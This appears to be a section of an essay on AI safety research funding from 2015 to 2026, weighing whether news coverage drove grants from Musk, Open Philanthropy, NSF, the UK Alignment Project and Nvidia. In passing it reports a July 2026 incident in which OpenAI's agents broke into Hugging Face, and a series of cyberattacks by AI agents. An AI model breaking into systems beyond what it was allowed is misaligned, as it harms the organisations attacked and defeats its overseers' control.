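| October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to a joint AI Safety Fund | $10 million | Pledge; about $3 million in grants in 2024 |
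| December 2023 | OpenAI, to outside researchers | $10 million | Pledge; about $9.9 million in grants in 2024 |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168 million | Commitments, including security and training |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy | $351 million | Commitments, on the same basis |
| February 2026 | Britain's AI Security Institute and partners | £27 million | Funding for some 60 projects |
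| October 2026 | Nvidia, to British researchers | $250 million | Pledge of computing over five years, not cash |
| All of 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments |

### Musk's gift

CSER (2015) announced the gift on 15 January, four days after the institute published its open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics.

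Musk capped the first round at $6 million and wanted the institute to pay it out evenly over three years, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). GiveWell, a charity evaluator, then ran Open Philanthropy with Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. By July the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. It held back the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas proved most promising.

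*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists some of the winners. Three teams would develop ways for AI systems to learn what people want by watching them. Another, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would study how to keep a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values. But the list also includes a study of AI's effects on the economy and a new centre for AI policy. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) introduced the whole programme as a way to keep AI from "going down Skynet's path", which fits only some of the projects.

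The largest grant was $1.5 million, but most were small. The institute had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. GiveWell thought this might have put off some strong applicants, and might partly explain why few projects were on deep learning, the technology later used to build ChatGPT.

GiveWell called the Future of Life Institute's grants the first explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and told a reporter that all previous investment had gone into making AI more intelligent (Carrier Management, 2015). That was an exaggeration, since donations already supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

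Kumar writes that the letter moved Musk to pay for the programme, and quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The letter probably mattered because its signatories showed him that respected researchers took the subject seriously, and that some of them might do the work if somebody paid for it. The news coverage can hardly have alerted him to a danger, since so much of it was about his own warnings. He had been warning about AI since the previous August, and he attended the institute's conference in Puerto Rico just before the letter came out.

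### A foundation that distrusted the coverage

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, also soon after the letter. Its leader, Holden Karnofsky, had once guessed that AI experts had good reasons not to worry about the danger. According to an Open Philanthropy essay, he changed his mind after getting to know AI researchers, seeing how people received Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and hearing about the Puerto Rico conference. A 2016 article, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, partly credits the Future of Life Institute with winning him over, and says his change of mind led to a grant for a new research centre built around Stuart Russell's interests.

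So the institute probably influenced the foundation, but through a conference closed to reporters. News stories seem to have made Karnofsky more cautious. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained in 2016 why the foundation planned to put more effort into the subject. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years about as much as the industrial revolution had. He also thought too few people were working on the risks "despite recent media attention". He worried that efforts to publicise the risks had already contributed to inaccurate stories, which could lead to bad regulation.

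The foundation looked for causes that were important, open to progress and neglected by others. By that standard, heavy news coverage could count against a cause, because it might attract other donors. A foundation that prides itself on finding neglected problems is also unlikely to credit the press for an idea, even if the press was the source. But Karnofsky complained about the coverage, which would be hard to explain if it had persuaded him.

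Funding then grew while loss of control probably became a smaller part of AI news. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about $40 million came from effective altruism alone in 2019. The estimates used different methods, so a fourfold increase is only a rough guess. Over similar years, the share of American AI articles using "killer robots" language fell from its 2015 peak.

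The next big donor, the FTX Future Fund, also arrived before ChatGPT. It was set up with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, and *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt that November, the same month ChatGPT came out.

### Public money in America and Britain

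The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the first awards from its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme on 31 October 2023 (NSF, 2023), one day after President Biden signed his executive order on AI and one day before the Bletchley summit opened. The date alone might suggest that that autumn's political events led to the funding.

NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), came out on 27 February, about three weeks before the date on the pause letter. A joint call by a government agency and private donors usually takes months to prepare, so the planning may well have started before ChatGPT's launch. The agency said it issued the call because AI systems were growing, gaining new abilities and entering settings where failures could be serious, such as health care and criminal justice. It wanted researchers to prevent several kinds of failure, including a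 system "competently achieving unintended objectives". This is close to the control question, although the call does not mention extinction or superintelligence.

NSF gave the first $10.9 million of a planned $20 million to eleven projects. Several were about robots, self-driving cars or power networks. A Harvard project would look for mathematical assurances that generative AI would behave as intended, in both the near and the long term. Open Philanthropy, a private donor concerned about advanced AI, supplied $5 million of the $20 million, and so helped to pay for a fairly conventional public engineering programme.

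British funding followed the news more closely. The government announced £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, a month after the pause letter but a week before Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became news and five weeks before the extinction statement. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists the taskforce's work as communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation, so the £100 million cannot all be counted as research funding.

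The taskforce's successor, now the AI Security Institute, started a separate research fund, the Alignment Project, in summer 2025, when British ministers were talking mainly about growth and security. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, gave a technical reason for the fund, telling the technology news site DIGIT that alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend, was "urgent and under-resourced" and falling behind the pace of AI development.

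By the time the project made its first awards, in February 2026, the government was also giving a commercial reason. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan calls trust one of the biggest barriers to the adoption of AI. If he meant it, public worry helped persuade the government to fund research on control, because ministers wanted people to be comfortable using the technology. News coverage may have contributed to that worry, but so may people's own experience with chatbots.

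The fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for about 60 projects in eight countries. The government also said that a second round would open that summer. According to the AI Security Institute's website, *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A funding total for 2026 that includes the promised round would therefore probably overstate what researchers received.

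### The growth of 2025 and 2026

The biggest increase came well after the burst of extinction stories in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million in commitments for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. The foundation's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Irving. The Alignment Project, which he had helped to launch a year earlier, had less than a quarter of that amount for all its projects.

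Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, was recommended for more than $70 million over two years. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of small grants in the field, made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million from 2017 until it closed in 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Another $68 million was for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Epoch's work may be useful to safety researchers, but most of it is not safety research, so even the foundation's own totals are too broad to be a strict count of safety research funding.

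Coefficient Giving gives several reasons for the increase. Many experts now expect AI to transform the world sooner than they used to, and the foundation's head of AI grantmaking agrees, citing rapid technical progress, AI systems that write software, and the leading companies' revenue. The foundation also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money, but it doesn't list news coverage as a reason for the increase.

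The monthly figures are stronger evidence of a possible link between funding and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The foundation committed $352 million the following month, about a third of what it expected to commit all year. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, had helped investigate the break-in. But the foundation had spent the spring changing its rules so that it could approve grants faster, and this alone could have produced a large total by late summer. The foundation mentions the break-in only when describing Redwood's work.

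Nvidia, the American chipmaker, made its pledge on 14 October. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), an Austrian news agency report, links the pledge to debate about the dark side of AI, which it says had dominated public attention for months after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI's abilities and its safety had to improve together. Of all the recent funding, this pledge has the strongest case for being a response to stories about loss of control, but that case rests on timing and a reporter's choice of context.

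Nvidia also had something to gain. *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers will get computing capacity from British cloud companies, not grant payments, and mentions planned investments in five British start-ups. The computing capacity may be very useful to researchers, but it won't pay their salaries. According to *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (The News International, 2026), the support is worth $50 million a year and will go to academic laboratories that study the safety of AI agents.

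### How much money in total

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $111.2 million in grants for 2024. The total covers research and related work on risks from advanced AI. It excludes university funding in general, AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and research on jobs, privacy, fairness and misinformation.

The largest uncertainty in the 2024 total is how much Open Philanthropy, the biggest donor, gave. The post counts $63.6 million, based on a public list of grants, while the foundation reports $168 million. Security work, training and unpublished grants may account for much of the difference. Using the foundation's figure nearly doubles the total, to about $216 million.

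The post estimates the companies' spending by multiplying the number of safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture by their average pay, then doubling the result to cover other costs. This gives about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is probably too low, since such companies spend heavily on computing. The post also mentions an estimate that universities contribute about as much as effective altruist donors do, but that depends on how much ordinary reliability research counts as AI safety.

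A later list, the *AI safety funder bulletin* of mid-2026, gives figures for individual donors that total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The real increase may be smaller. Some money is counted twice, because large donors give to smaller funds that are also on the list. The 2026 figure of $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is a projection made by doubling the amount for the first half of the year. Another $250 million is projected from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

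Individual organisations can cause the same double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to one research group from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The bulletin lists all three as donors, so adding FAR.AI's $30 million to the donors' totals would count much of it twice.

Other recent awards are easy to mistake for safety research:

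- Rojas (2026), in *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research*, describes support for doctoral students in 38 countries. Their subjects extend across computer science and include programming languages.
- Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million, mainly for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer. This is policy work.
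- EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) concerns AI's effects on children. Those effects can be serious, but they don't depend on anyone losing control of a system.

These sums can't be compared with a reliable total for all AI research, because companies do much of it and rarely separate it from product development. As a partial comparison, the NSF had about $1 billion a year for computer science. The $10 million a year for its safety programme was equal to about 1% of that, and Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the $10 million. In Britain, the main public research funder announced £117 million in 2022 to train doctoral students in AI, more than four times the funding for the Alignment Project. Some of those students would work on trustworthy AI, but others would apply AI to health, farming or defence.

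Private investment was larger still. Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, about 90 times the $111.2 million itemised for safety the following year. That investment had to pay for much more than research, so the ratio overstates the gap in research funding. But funding for AI safety could grow very quickly and still be a small share of the money going into AI.

### Money for research on machine minds

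Machine consciousness was often in the news in the 1990s, but research on it does not appear to have received much money, though nobody seems to have added up the total. The most visible spending on the question was Hugh Loebner's contest, which paid its first winner $1,500. In the mid-2000s a British research council gave roughly half a million pounds to a team led by Owen Holland at the University of Essex to explore machine consciousness by building a robot with a model of itself. The grant was substantial for one team, but it did not start a large field.

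Much of the relevant research would have been funded under other labels. Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers argued in *Time* about Cog, a robot built by engineers at MIT, but a funder could reasonably have listed the project under robotics. Research on perception, memory or language could also bear on whether machines think without being about that question. Adding up the funding for "machine consciousness" would therefore give too low a total, and widening the search to "cognition" would bring in a great deal of work that had nothing to do with machines.

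Research on AI consciousness and welfare now has some dedicated donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, as a supporter of work on AI welfare, and says Longview runs a Digital Minds Fund. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* says Longview helped start research on digital sentience in 2025. Neither gives an amount for this work. Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025 to everything the bulletin counts as AI safety, including preventing misuse. Even if all of that had gone to AI welfare, it would have been less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to safety and related work that year.

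Research on controlling AI gets far more money than research on machine minds, but Longview and Macroscopic support both. A donor who expects very capable AI soon has reason to ask whether people can control it and whether it might suffer.

### Whether coverage caused the money

Most of the growth in funding came in 2025 and 2026, while stories about extinction may have peaked in 2023. The annual totals fit two explanations: coverage may have had little effect, or its effect may have been slow because students who read about AI risk in 2023 needed time to train, and organisations needed time to hire them before using large grants.

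Advances in AI could also have caused both the news coverage and the grants. ChatGPT gave reporters something new to write about and changed the minds of researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. Coefficient Giving says that progress in AI changed its expectations. If advances in AI caused both, funding and coverage would have risen together even if the coverage had not influenced donors.

The AI boom has also made some donors much richer. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) wrote that the boom seemed likely to bring a surge of new philanthropy to Coefficient Giving and others. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, though the bulletin lists it as giving nothing to AI safety in 2025. As AI companies become more valuable, their shareholders can give more to safety research, whether or not the press is interested in it.

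Funding can also lead to coverage. The Future of Life Institute received its huge cryptocurrency donation two years before it published the pause letter. Open Philanthropy has supported the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Grants and articles might therefore rise together because donors had funded the organisations that made the news.

A better test would use the dates when funders first discussed each grant. Coefficient Giving says it took 12 days from their first conversation to approve $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who is setting up an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. A foundation that can act this fast could have responded to the July break-in by August. If it was already discussing most of the August grants in June, the break-in did not prompt those grants.
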